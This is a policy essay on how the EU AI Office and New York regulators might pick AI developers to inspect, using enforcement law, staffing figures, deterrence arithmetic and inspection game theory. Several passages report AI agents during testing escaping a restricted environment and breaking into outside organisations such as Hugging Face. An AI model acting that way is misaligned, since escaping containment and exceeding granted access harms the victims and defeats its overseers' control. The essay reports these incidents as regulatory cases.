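# How an AI Regulator Should Choose Which Developers to Inspect

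## What an AI inspection is and why regulators can do so few

An AI inspection is a compulsory check by a public regulator on a developer, meaning a company that trains an AI model and makes it available to others. EU law calls such a company a "provider". The check can be as simple as a letter asking for documents, or it can involve outside testers working on the model with the same access as the developer's own engineers.

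These powers are new in Europe and the United States. The European Union's powers took effect on 2 August 2026, and New York State starts enforcing its law in January 2027. Neither has the staff to look closely at every developer every year, so each needs a selection rule, meaning a method for deciding whom to inspect, how deeply and how often. Tax authorities, factory inspectorates and bank supervisors have had the same shortage for decades, and most of the evidence about selection rules comes from them.

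The EU's powers come from the AI Act, a 2024 law. Part of it covers general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks and which other companies build into their own products. Developers of the models "with systemic risk" must also assess and reduce dangers such as large cyberattacks, help with biological weapons, or loss of human control over the model. National authorities enforce much of the Act. But only the European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the rules on general-purpose models, through a department called the AI Office (Marcelin 2026, *Enforcement of the AI Act*).

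### The powers, from a letter to a recall

The formal step that takes the least work is a request for information. *Article 91*, in the European Commission's official text, lets the Commission demand the documentation that the Act already obliges a developer to keep, plus anything else it needs to judge compliance. The letter must give its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline, and mention the fines for a false or incomplete answer. Most of the work is drafting the questions and reading the replies. The AI Office sent its first such letters on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

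When a regulator requests information by letter, it has to rely on the developer's own answer. Several civil-society groups make the same complaint about the whole EU regime in an open letter, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). They say the most demanding duties rest on what developers declare about themselves, and they want the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations, for instance on how much computing power a developer used or how its model did in safety tests.

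The Act also provides for an optional "structured dialogue", a formal conversation that the AI Office can open before it sends a request, asks for access to a model, or asks for corrective measures. Since August 2025, the Office has also held informal "technical compliance dialogues" with developers. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Office views these informal talks as "a first tool of choice" and may turn to its formal powers if they are not enough. The talks are not inspections in the strict sense, but they presumably occupy many of the same people.

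The next step is to evaluate the model itself. *Article 92*, also in the European Commission's text, allows this on two grounds, and in both cases the AI Office must first consult the AI Board, where the member states are represented. The first ground is that the information from an Article 91 request was insufficient to assess compliance. The second is to investigate systemic risk, in particular after an alert from the Act's scientific panel, and it covers only models with systemic risk. So the Commission could choose at random which developers receive an information request, but on this wording it probably couldn't choose at random which models to evaluate just to check compliance, because it would first have to request information and find it insufficient.

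How far the taking apart can go is set out in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). Testers may get access to:

- the model's source code and its weights, which are the numbers the model learned in training and which together make up the model
- the infrastructure that hosts it
- the state of the system while it is running, which they may both inspect and modify
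- anything else that the developer's own employees can reach

The Commission may also order the developer to switch off any logging that would record what the testers do. The regulation's stated reason is to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. A developer who could read the test questions would know which dangers the inspectors were probing and could fix only the answers to those questions.

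The Commission can hire outside experts for this work. It must consider their independence, including any contracts with a developer over at least the previous twelve months, and the developer may object to the choice. These conditions narrow an already small pool of candidates. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes the AI Office's own unit for these models as small and the pool of qualified independent evaluators as "thinner still". A scientific panel of 60 independent experts can also help. The Commission announced their appointment in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (European Commission, 2026).

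If an inspection finds a problem, the European Commission can use *Article 93* to ask the developer to comply with its basic duties, to reduce a systemic risk that an evaluation has substantiated, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The developer can instead offer commitments during a structured dialogue, and the Commission can make those binding and close the matter. In urgent cases, the 2026 regulation lets the Commission keep a model off the market on a prima facie finding of infringement, before it opens proceedings.

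Fines come last, and the European Commission's text of *Article 101* caps them at 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same cap applies whether a developer breaks the rules, ignores a request for information or answers it misleadingly, refuses access to its model, or fails to carry out a corrective measure. This matters for choosing whom to inspect, because a developer can't lower its maximum fine by refusing an inspection. Christoph gives a lower cap of 1% or €7.5 million for refusing information or access, but the Article contains no such tier.

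These powers have a gap. In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped a restricted test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to New York Times reporting summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), it was unclear whether the AI Office could act on the break-in, because the Act excludes most of the testing a developer does before releasing a model. More frequent inspections would not help with conduct that the law may not cover.

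### The people available to do it

A Commission official told Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, that the AI Office had 145 staff at the end of July 2026, including 34 working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told a member of parliament that the safety unit had over 40 people, as Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts the figure at 36. On any of these counts, about seventy people staff the two units that matter most for inspection.

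By mid-September 2025, 27 companies had signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. Seventy people would be fewer than three per signatory, even if they worked on nothing else. But the AI Office also supervises AI systems that developers build on their own models, and systems inside the largest online platforms and search engines, as Politis notes in *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*.

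The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, but Soares reports that they still depend on the EU's 2027 budget. The posts are probably for the same 38 people whom McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, described as joining the Office at the start of August. Even with them, the two units would have only about 110 staff. Christoph reports that the think tank Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The German member of parliament Axel Voss has asked for 200 in the two units.

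Low pay and hiring constraints both make it hard for the Office to recruit technical staff. Transformer found that in 2025 the Office was advertising salaries between $55,000 and $120,000, while technical staff at the leading AI companies could easily earn seven figures. Recruits had to be EU citizens, there was pressure to balance nationalities, and hiring took several months, during which some candidates accepted other jobs. Britain's AI Security Institute, which can hire from nearly anywhere, had a larger team of testers, with around 250 staff at the time, about 90 of them technical. But Britain had no law equivalent to the AI Act, so the Institute lacked compulsory powers.

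New York is at an earlier stage. Governor Kathy Hochul announced the first full-time hire for the state's AI oversight office, DIGIT, on 21 September 2026, according to Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026). The law behind the office, the RAISE Act, resembles one that California has passed. It requires large developers to register, publish a safety framework, file quarterly assessments of catastrophic risk, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The state's attorney general is setting up a separate enforcement unit and was still hiring for it in November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). She can sue over missing reports and materially false or misleading statements. This looks more like a reporting regime than an inspecting one, and someone will still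 have to decide which developers' reports to question.

### What a small chance of inspection does

With so few inspections, most of their value has to come from developers who never receive one. The economist Gary Becker set out the standard arithmetic in 1968, in *Crime and Punishment: An Economic Approach*. A would-be offender compares the gain from breaking a rule with the expected penalty, which is the detection probability times the size of the penalty. If g is the gain, p the detection probability and F the fine, the rule deters when

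p × F > g

For inspections, p combines the chance that the regulator inspects a developer with the chance that the inspectors then find the violation. If the regulator sends a letter to every developer, it inspects all of them but has a low chance of finding a violation, because a developer can write a misleading answer. A full evaluation is more likely to find a violation, but the regulator can inspect few developers this way.

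Suppose a developer has a turnover of €2 billion, so its fine is capped at €60 million, and it saves €5 million by skipping a round of legally required safety testing. Its regulator oversees thirty developers, evaluates three of them a year at random, and finds this sort of violation in half the evaluations where it exists. Then p is 10% times 50%, or 5%, and the expected penalty is €3 million, which is less than the developer saves. With five evaluations a year, the developer would break even. With six, the expected penalty would rise to €6 million and the developer would expect to lose money. Three evaluations a year that never missed a violation would also bring the expected penalty to €6 million.

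The result depends heavily on the size of the fine. Article 101 requires fines to be proportionate, and a first offence may well draw much less than the ceiling. If the developer expects a fine of €20 million, the regulator has to evaluate fifteen of the thirty to reach break-even. The long period for imposing fines strengthens deterrence. Under the European Commission's 2026 regulation, the Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine, and each request for information restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years. A 5% chance of detection in each of five years adds up to about 23%, provided that the skipped tests leave a trace that later inspectors can still find.

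In Becker's model it is usually cheaper to raise the fine than to catch more offenders, because catching people takes staff. The EU has some room to rely on large fines with the biggest companies. Christoph puts 3% of turnover for Alphabet, Google's parent, at more than €9 billion, so even a 5% chance of a fine that size is an expected loss of more than €450 million. New York has almost no room, because its law caps penalties in the attorney general's suits at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, EconoTimes reports. A developer that saves $2 million by a first violation comes out ahead even if the state is certain to catch it, so no rule for choosing whom to inspect would deter it unless it also fears for its reputation.

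Economists and criminologists distinguish specific deterrence, the effect of an inspection on the inspected firm's later conduct, from general deterrence, the effect of possible inspection on everyone else. General deterrence depends on what the others believe p to be. The EU's Digital Services Act, which governs large online platforms, may offer an example. None of the European Commission's early proceedings produced a fine in the first year, yet Christoph argues that platforms which might have treated compliance as a formality changed course once they saw the Commission asking questions and publishing preliminary findings. He offers no measurement of this, so his claim is best taken as an informed observer's impression.

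General deterrence can also fail if developers can work out who is on the list. Those who are not on it know that their own p is close to zero, so the fine does almost nothing to deter them.

### Three aims that pick different developers

A regulator that can do only one evaluation could be trying to find the most violations, prevent the most harm, or get the most uninspected developers to comply. People often conflate these goals under the word "risk". Three invented developers show how much the goals can differ.

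Alder is a small company that releases many models and neglects its paperwork. Inspectors would find missing documentation on nearly all of them, but little harm would result. Birch has the most capable model on the market and a competent legal department. Its safeguards against cyberattack are weak, and there is a 2% chance this year that someone uses the model to cause €5 billion of damage. An evaluation would halve that chance. Every other developer already expects regulators to inspect Birch, so they would learn nothing from an inspection. Cedar is a mid-sized developer. Twenty similar companies assume that regulators never inspect developers of their size, and inspecting Cedar would persuade four of them to start doing their safety tests.

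| Developer | Violations found | Harm prevented at the developer itself | Other developers that start to comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 6 | €1 million | 0 |
| Birch | 2 | €50 million | 0 |
| Cedar | 1 | €4 million | 4 |

A regulator that measures its success by the number of violations it finds will inspect Alder, while one that wants to prevent harm directly will inspect Birch. The figure for Birch is the inspection effect, meaning the harm that the visit would prevent, and it is only half of the company's predicted harm of €100 million. If the evaluation could not change anything, the predicted harm would be just as high, but the visit would prevent none of it. A regulator concerned with the developers it will never reach will inspect Cedar.

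Chloé Touzet of the advocacy group SaferAI told Soares that the AI Office should concentrate its limited staff on the few developers with the most capable models. This is a strong argument for inspecting Birch, given how large the harms could be. The drawback is that the twenty-one companies of Cedar's size will notice that they are unlikely to be inspected.

The third aim seems to be part of the second, since compliance by other developers matters only because it prevents harm, so the two can be compared by how much harm they prevent. Suppose each developer that follows Cedar's example also prevents €4 million of harm. With four followers, Cedar's total would be €20 million, still well short of Birch's. With twelve, it would be €52 million, and Cedar would be the better visit. The choice therefore depends on how many developers respond to a visit to another developer, which for AI developers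 is still a guess.

The regulator may not need to pick Cedar in particular, either. Companies in Cedar's position respond to the chance of being inspected. If the regulator announced that it would choose one of the twenty-one at random each year, and the companies believed it, they might comply to much the same degree whichever one was chosen.

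## The EU AI Office's first requests, August to October 2026

The AI Office made its first real choice between developers in August 2026. It didn't name the companies it wrote to that month, so outsiders have to infer its selection rule from what officials said afterwards.

### From informal talks to formal letters

When the Office's powers began, it already had two incidents to deal with. One was the break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI disclosed in July. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that an agent (an AI model that works through a task on its own) had used an unknown flaw in the test environment to get onto the internet, and over five days had broken into several outside computers on its way to Hugging Face. About a week after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude model had broken into three outside organisations during tests. Claude already had internet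 access, which Anthropic said an outside testing company called Irregular had given it because of a "misunderstanding".

The Commission's response went as follows:

- 31 July: Commission officials said they were in talks with both companies about the break-ins, according to Foo, in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.
- 2 August: the Office's enforcement powers took effect.
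- 24 August: the Office sent its first formal letters, under the title "Simple request for information", as Mätzler reports.
- 26 August: Henna Virkkunen described the letters in an interview, published in French as Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.
- 1 September: the news that dozens of companies had received requests became public more widely, with a statement from Virkkunen, in Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026).
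- 11 September: a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told developers to "get their house in order" and said the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had not threatened a recall over specific incidents before.
- 9 October: the German press reported that the Commission wanted information from OpenAI and Anthropic about the attacks, for instance in Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026).
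- 14 October: the story reached a wider audience through Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).
- By 24 November: the Commission had asked both companies how many incidents there had been, where these had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk.
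- 4 December: Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings against both companies could open in December or January. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only sent requests and was assessing the replies, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

The word "simple" in the title probably refers to a two-step procedure. Euractiv explains that if a developer ignores a request, the Commission can send another, and the developer risks a fine if it doesn't reply to that one either. On this account, the only consequence of ignoring the August letter would be a second letter.

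### Two selection rules in one round

The August round covered two subjects, copyright and safety, and the Office seems to have picked the recipients for each in a different way.

More than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with EU copyright law. The Act obliges developers to publish a summary of a model's training data on an official form. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission wrote to developers that had not published the form or had not answered its informal questions about copyright. Anyone can check whether a form is online, so the first criterion takes almost no effort to apply and leaves little room for favouritism. The rule also lets every developer stay off the list by doing what the law requires.

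The list's weakness is that a developer can stay off it by publishing a form with very little in it. Euractiv had reported earlier that many developers gave only cursory information about their data. To catch these developers, the Office would have to read the forms and know enough to doubt them. The list probably includes more than small companies with poor paperwork. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*, quoted an official in March as saying that larger developers were hesitant to share information, including in this summary, while some smaller ones had been forthcoming.

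The Commission sent its safety questions to leading developers. Virkkunen said that some makers of "the most advanced" models had received requests, and that others had not because the Commission had been in very close dialogue with them in recent months. The Commission therefore seems to have started with the developers of the most capable models and excluded those already talking to the Office. It asked the rest how they stop people, or the AI itself, from stealing the model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. According to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), Virkkunen told the Act's scientific panel in October that the security questions also covered whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

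Virkkunen did not say which developers the Commission had crossed off, and the reports support two readings.

On one reading, OpenAI and Anthropic avoided a formal request for over a month because they were in close dialogue with the Commission. Both had been in contact with it for months. Sharecast News (2026) reported that by 11 May the Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic about Mythos, then the company's latest model. By the end of July, it was talking to both companies about their models' recent break-ins at other organisations. Euronews' account, as Constantin relays it, also fits this reading. It says the Office sent the two companies requests after finding the documents they had handed over voluntarily insufficient. Stanciuc dates those requests to October.

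On the other reading, both companies received letters in August along with the other recipients, and the October reports only named them. Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026), which reports an interview with Virkkunen, seems to take this view and says the Commission had previously confirmed requests to more than 30 companies without naming any. The three topics Virkkunen listed in a speech in Dublin on 14 October (security, outside evaluation and monitoring of use) are also the August topics. In that case, the Commission crossed some other developers off its list, and the public doesn't know which.

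A developer that wants to avoid the next safety letter can't tell how much dialogue is enough, or whether dialogue about an unrelated product counts. The Office also has to judge which developers are cooperating. An experiment with factory inspectors in Gujarat, India, offers evidence on how well that kind of discretion works.

The copyright letters went to companies with missing paperwork, like the invented developer Alder, and the safety letters went to companies with very capable models, like the invented Birch. A company like Cedar, the third invented developer, would have received neither, even if it had skipped its safety tests, because it has published its form and doesn't make one of the most advanced models. Before the powers took effect, Christoph had described a broader approach of asking every signatory of the code of practice to show how it was meeting its commitments. That would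 have included Cedar if it had signed. The alternative he described, waiting for a specific failure, is closer to what happened with OpenAI and Anthropic.

### More trust for companies that sign the Code

A developer can sign the code of practice and follow its three chapters, or show in some other way that it complies with the Act. But the Commission has said in its guidelines that it will treat the two groups differently. Christoph reports that signatories can expect more trust, and that developers that don't sign can expect more requests for information and will have to answer in more detail. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI have signed. Meta is the most prominent company that has not.

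There are good reasons for this policy. The Office is too small to question every developer at length, and it already knows more about signatories because they have committed to a common set of practices. A non-signatory has to explain its own method from scratch, so some of the extra questions would be necessary under any policy. The policy also rewards cooperation. Opening up early takes staff time, and developers would have less reason to do it if they then received as many letters as those that had refused to talk.

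The objection is that signing costs little, and a dishonest developer has more reason to sign than an honest one, which gains only lighter correspondence. The developer in the earlier example risks a €60 million fine if it skips safety tests to save €5 million. If it stays outside the Code and has a 10% chance of being caught, its expected penalty is €6 million, so it does the tests. If signing lowers that chance to 4%, the expected penalty falls to €2.4 million, and the developer comes out ahead by signing and skipping the tests as long as signing costs less than €2.6 million.

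A signature has practical consequences, since the Office can hold a signatory to its commitments. But OpenAI and Anthropic had both signed, and models from both had broken into other organisations during tests. These two cases suggest that the Office can't infer much from a signature about how well a developer contains its models. They don't show that signatories are worse than other developers, particularly since OpenAI and Anthropic build some of the most capable models and disclosed what had happened.

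Dialogue has the same problem, because a company can be very open about the things it likes to show, and a large one has the staff for many meetings. In May, Regnier welcomed OpenAI's "transparency" after the company offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model for finding flaws in software, Sharecast News reported. The break-in at Hugging Face happened two months later. OpenAI had offered access to a product that it also meant to make available to European businesses and governments. That access would not have shown the Commission how OpenAI ran its own tests.

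The AI Office could keep most of the benefit by sending trusted signatories shorter requests without lowering the chance of a real check. In the example, the signatory would answer fewer questions but still face a detection probability of 10%, and would not gain by cheating. The Commission's guidelines, as Christoph describes them, concern the number and detail of requests, so they probably allow this.

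It is not yet clear whether the Office has applied the policy. Both developers that Virkkunen named in October are signatories. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral did not immediately answer when Euractiv asked whether the Commission had contacted them. Christoph argues that the policy gives companies a reason to sign if the Office enforces it visibly, but as of early December outsiders could see very little enforcement.

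### How leads reach the Office

The requests about the break-ins came from a lead, a piece of information that points to a particular developer. The Office has several channels for leads. The Act obliges developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents. Mätzler reports that the Office has also launched a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for companies that build products on other developers' models. The scientific panel can send alerts too, but it has only just started work. It held its second regular meeting, and its first in person, on 23 November, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

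These channels are too new for statistics, so the last column here is guesswork.

| Channel | Who has to notice the problem | What probably won't come through it |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | The developer itself | Incidents that the developer misses or decides not to count |
| Complaints | A user, a victim or a competitor | Harm that nobody can trace to a model, or that hasn't happened yet |
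| Whistleblower tool | An employee | Problems at small companies, where colleagues could easily guess the source |
| Downstream companies | A business that builds on the model | Faults that don't affect its own product |
| Scientific panel alerts | Independent experts | Conduct inside a developer that leaves no trace outside |

Several of these channels depend on the developer more than they seem to. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that Anthropic itself told the three organisations that Claude had broken into them. They might have found out anyway, but a victim can't complain about a break-in it doesn't know about, so in such a case the complaint tool works only if the developer has already told the victim. Euractiv reported that OpenAI notified the EU under the Act of the Hugging Face break-in.

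Even an honest developer has considerable freedom in what it reports. In September, OpenAI said the industry had no established standard for disclosing such behaviour during training, evaluation or deployment, according to a PYMNTS report citing Reuters. In November, the Commission was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, which suggests it didn't have a full count.

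This makes the number of reports a poor guide to danger. If two developers' models each cause ten incidents in a year, a developer that monitors closely might detect and report eight, while one that hardly monitors might detect two and report one. A regulator that goes by reports will inspect the careful developer, and both companies will learn that looking for incidents makes an inspection more likely. The regulator can fine a developer for failing to report, but only after finding out about the incident in some other way.

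A regulator that only follows leads will also miss violations that have no victim. If a developer skips a test for whether its model could help someone build a weapon, nothing happens that day and nobody outside the company finds out. If Birch's 2% chance of a major cyberattack stayed the same every year, the regulator would wait fifty years on average for an attack to draw its attention to Birch, and by then the damage would be done.

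Leads can reveal problems that nobody thought to include in a list drawn up in advance. The break-ins gave the Office evidence about containment that it could otherwise have got only by examining the test environments itself. The Office should not ignore leads, but if it relies on them for its whole inspection programme, the least watchful developers will get the least attention.

### Whether the Act covers a test that goes wrong

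The Office may have picked two cases that the Act doesn't cover. Constantin reports that lawyers argue the Act's research exemption puts both tests entirely outside its scope. But Stanciuc writes that people familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks properly during internal research.

The disagreement is over what the developer's duty to assess and reduce risks covers. If it covers only what happens with a model once it is on the market, then a break-in during earlier tests falls under other laws, such as those against hacking. If a developer that already sells powerful models in Europe has a continuing duty to manage the risks they create, then careless testing could be evidence that it is failing in that duty. So it may matter a good deal whether the models in these tests were already available in Europe. On 11 September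 the Commission would not say which model versions were available there, according to Cornelißen.

The Commission has sounded confident in public. Regnier said the Act was "fully enforced", and the EU insists the law is powerful enough because it forces companies to assess and reduce risks under threat of fines or bans (AFP, *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, Digital Journal, 2026). That doesn't answer the lawyers' point about when the duty to assess and reduce risks starts.

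A regulator choosing its targets also has to consider its chance of winning. If a developer thinks the Commission has only an even chance of winning on the research exemption, the developer's expected penalty is half what it would otherwise be. A formal proceeding would also tie up scarce staff in a dispute over the scope of the law. Companies that have published no training-data form have no such defence, and on those grounds alone the Office would do better to pursue them.

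The harder case could still be worth taking, because a decision on the exemption would settle the question for every developer that tests powerful models, including those the Office will never inspect. If the Commission won, they would all have to treat internal tests as something a regulator might examine, and if it lost, legislators would at least know what to change. Alder, Birch and Cedar offer no such benefit, so a regulator that counted only the harm prevented at the developer itself could undervalue the harder case.

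### Developers outside the EU

Most of the relevant companies are not European. According to Constantin, Virkkunen said the Office had begun by writing to the companies behind the leading models, wherever in the world they were based. Several Chinese companies had received binding requests, she told Inside IT's interviewers. The Office can easily send requests abroad. It also expects developers to have appointed a representative by now, Mätzler writes, so there should be someone to receive them.

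Getting a useful answer from a developer outside the EU is harder. The people who understand the model, and often the computers it runs on, are in another country, and a developer with no property in the EU can ignore a fine more easily than one with offices and customers there. The Commission's best option is to restrict access to the European market, which works well only against companies that earn a lot there. A recall also does little about a model whose weights people have already downloaded, since they can keep running their copies.

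Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026) reports that in May Commission officials planned a trip to San Francisco to learn more about Mythos and to ask Anthropic to make the model available in the EU. It is awkward for a regulator to ask a favour of a company it will be able to fine ten weeks later. If the company can respond to a hard inspection by keeping its next model out of Europe, the regulator may be tempted to focus on developers that can't leave the European market. Those developers would tend to be European, whether or not their models were the most dangerous.

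Sometimes a government, rather than the developer, decides who can access a model. Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut* (2026) reports that on 12 June Anthropic announced it had suspended access to two of its most powerful models after an order from the US Department of Commerce on national security grounds, which affected users in Europe. If a future order also kept foreign regulators away from a model, the AI Office would be unable to test it even if its developer were first on the list for inspection.

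## The inspection game: one inspector and many developers

So far the regulator has set the chance of inspection and the developer has taken it as given. But each side also has a reason to predict what the other will do. A developer that expects an inspection this year will run its safety tests, and a regulator that expects a developer to run its tests would rather inspect a different one. Game theorists call this an inspection game. Solving it gives an inspection rate and shows how much a regulator gains if it can announce that rate and stick to it.

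### Origins in arms control

*Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) defines an inspection game as a mathematical model of an inspector who checks whether someone is meeting a legal obligation, such as an arms control treaty, that they may have an interest in breaking. According to *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002), the field grew out of disarmament problems in the 1960s and spread to accounting, insurance and environmental surveillance.

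One of the earliest models came from Melvin Dresher, a mathematician at the RAND Corporation, in 1962. His inspector has fewer inspections than there are periods in which the other side could cheat. The smallest case has two periods and one inspection. The other side can cheat once, gaining 1 if the inspector stays away and losing 1 if he inspects, and it can see whether he has already used his inspection. If he always inspected in the same period, the other side would cheat in the one he skipped, so his best plan is to inspect in the first period with a probability of one third. The other side then expects to gain one third, whether it cheats at once or waits to see what he does.

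A regulator has the same problem if developers know how many evaluations it can run each year and it announces each one as it happens. Once it has run the last one, developers know they won't be evaluated until January.

In 1966 the mathematician Michael Maschler studied an inspector who announces his plan in advance and keeps to it. This inspector can do much better than one who doesn't commit to a plan, and the simplest version of the game shows why.

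### Solving the game for one developer

Suppose a regulator oversees one developer, which can either comply with the law or violate it, for instance by skipping a required safety test. The regulator can inspect or stay away, and for now an inspection always finds a violation. The game needs four amounts, here in millions of euros:

- b = 10, the developer's gain from a violation if the regulator stays away
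- F = 40, the developer's overall loss from a violation if the regulator inspects
- k = 1, the cost of an inspection to the regulator
- L = 20, the loss that an inspection prevents when the developer is violating

| | Regulator inspects | Regulator stays away |
|---|---|---|
| Developer complies | Developer 0, regulator −1 | Developer 0, regulator 0 |
| Developer violates | Developer −40, regulator −1 | Developer +10, regulator −20 |

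In equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its own behaviour, both the regulator and the developer have to be unpredictable. If the regulator always inspected, the developer would always comply, and the inspections would waste money. If the regulator never inspected, the developer would always violate the rules, and an inspection would be well worth its cost.

Call the inspection rate p. The developer has no preference between complying and violating when its expected gain equals its expected loss:

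(1 − p) × b = p × F, so p = b / (b + F)

Call the violation rate q. Inspecting costs the regulator k, and staying away costs it L whenever the developer violates. It has no preference when

k = q × L, so q = k / L

With the numbers above, the regulator inspects 20% of the time (10/50), and the developer violates 5% of the time (1/20). The condition for p is the same as Becker's, except that F here is the fine minus the developer's gain.

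The probability q is easier to think of as the share of developers who are violating at any time, since real companies don't decide at random whether to break the law. If there were thirty such developers, about one or two would be violating, and the regulator couldn't tell which.

Oddly, the inspection rate depends only on the developer's gain and penalty, and the violation rate depends only on the regulator's costs. Halving the cost of an inspection would therefore halve violations, to 2.5%, while raising the fine would not change them.

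### Whether higher penalties reduce violations

Suppose legislators raise the developer's loss from 40 to 90. The inspection rate falls to 10/100, or 10%, and the violation rate stays at 5%. The higher penalty at first makes the developer more cautious, but the regulator responds by inspecting less, and the developer goes back to violating as often as before.

Tsebelis (1990) made this argument about criminals and the police in *Penalty has no Impact on Crime*. *Penalty and Crime* (Tsebelis, 1993) reported the same result for two other games, one in which neither side has full information about the other and one in which the players have more options. In both, changing the penalties changed what the police did but not the level of crime.

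The result depends on the regulator inspecting less when fines go up, which an agency with a fixed staff might well not do. If it kept inspecting 20% of the time after the penalty rose to 90, a violation would bring the developer an expected gain of 8 and an expected loss of 18, so the developer would comply. The EU's AI Office already has far too few people for its work, so it seems very unlikely to cut its total inspections because fines had risen. It might move inspectors to other developers, though, and the original developer would then be inspected less, as the result assumes.

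A second objection is that the two sides' payoffs may be connected. *Is the Severity of the Penalty an Effective Deterrent?* (2016) calls Tsebelis's result misleading for this reason, using tax evasion as its example. If the regulator counts the developer's loss as its own gain, as a treasury might, an inspection that finds a violation is worth L + F, and the violation rate becomes k / (L + F). The rate is 1.7% when F is 40 and 0.9% when F is 90, so a higher penalty does reduce violations.

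Lin, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Forgetting*, found something similar in a model of AI companies that must remove personal data from a trained system. The company chooses how thoroughly to delete, and an auditor who values the income from fines chooses how many tests to run. Higher fines led to more thorough deletion, but each further increase had less effect.

*Does Punishment Matter?* rebuilt Tsebelis's game using findings from studies mainly in the United Kingdom, and concluded that harsher punishment may reduce offending after all. It also found that rewarding people who obey the law was a more certain way to reduce offending.

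The laboratory evidence is mixed. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026), which reviews this literature, reports that higher punishment leads people playing the inspector to inspect less, as Tsebelis's argument requires, but that people playing the offender respond to penalties more than the equilibrium predicts. These results support a weaker claim than the one in Tsebelis's title. Higher fines probably reduce violations somewhat, but some of the effect disappears if the regulator responds by inspecting less.

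### What a regulator gains by announcing its rate

In equilibrium, the regulator expects to lose 1 million per developer whether or not it inspects. An inspection costs 1 million, and not inspecting carries a 5% chance of losing 20 million. Raising the fine, F, doesn't help because neither of these depends on it.

Now suppose the regulator can commit to an inspection rate before the developer decides whether to comply. It announces 21%, slightly above b / (b + F), and the developer believes it. A violation now brings an expected gain of 7.9 and an expected loss of 8.4, so the developer complies. The regulator inspects about one year in five, at an average cost of 0.21 million a year, and there are no violations. Higher penalties also become useful again. With F at 90, the regulator can announce 11% and get the same compliance for about half the money.

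Das, Yu and Zhang (2026) proved a more general version of this last point in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*. In their model, many people each report which category they belong to, and an auditor commits to a checking rate for each category. If the penalty goes up, the auditor can lower the rates in proportion without changing anyone's incentives, so a higher penalty never makes the auditor worse off.

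Their simplest example also shows how sharp the threshold can be. Half the people belong in a low category that pays 1 and half in a high category that pays 2, and the penalty for a false claim to the high category is 4. If the auditor checks fewer than a quarter of the high claims, everyone claims to be high. If she checks more than a quarter, everyone tells the truth. At exactly a quarter, people in the low category do equally well by lying or telling the truth, and the auditor's worst-case payoff is 0.25, compared with almost 1.875 just above a quarter. Das and colleagues assume the worst case throughout. That seems right for a regulator too, so a rate exactly at the threshold isn't worth announcing.

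Lin and colleagues compared an auditor who announces how intensively she will test a company's data deletion with one who keeps it to herself. Announcing always gave her a higher overall payoff, but it didn't always improve compliance. If she cared enough about fine income and the cost of testing, she announced less testing, and the company deleted data less thoroughly. So a regulator whose budget depends on fines might announce too little testing.

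In their simulations, announcing raised the auditor's payoff by up to 2,549% over that of an auditor who ignored the company's likely reaction. They calibrated the simulations on a small program for recognising handwritten digits, so the direction of the result is more informative than its size.

### Publish the rate, hide the draw

An inspection rate deters only developers that believe it. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) models this effect among people who game automated decisions. If an auditor commits to a visible audit rate, people respond to that rate, but if she hides it, they respond to their own estimate. In the paper's model, that estimate is never higher than the true rate and may be lower, in which case the same amount of auditing deters less gaming.

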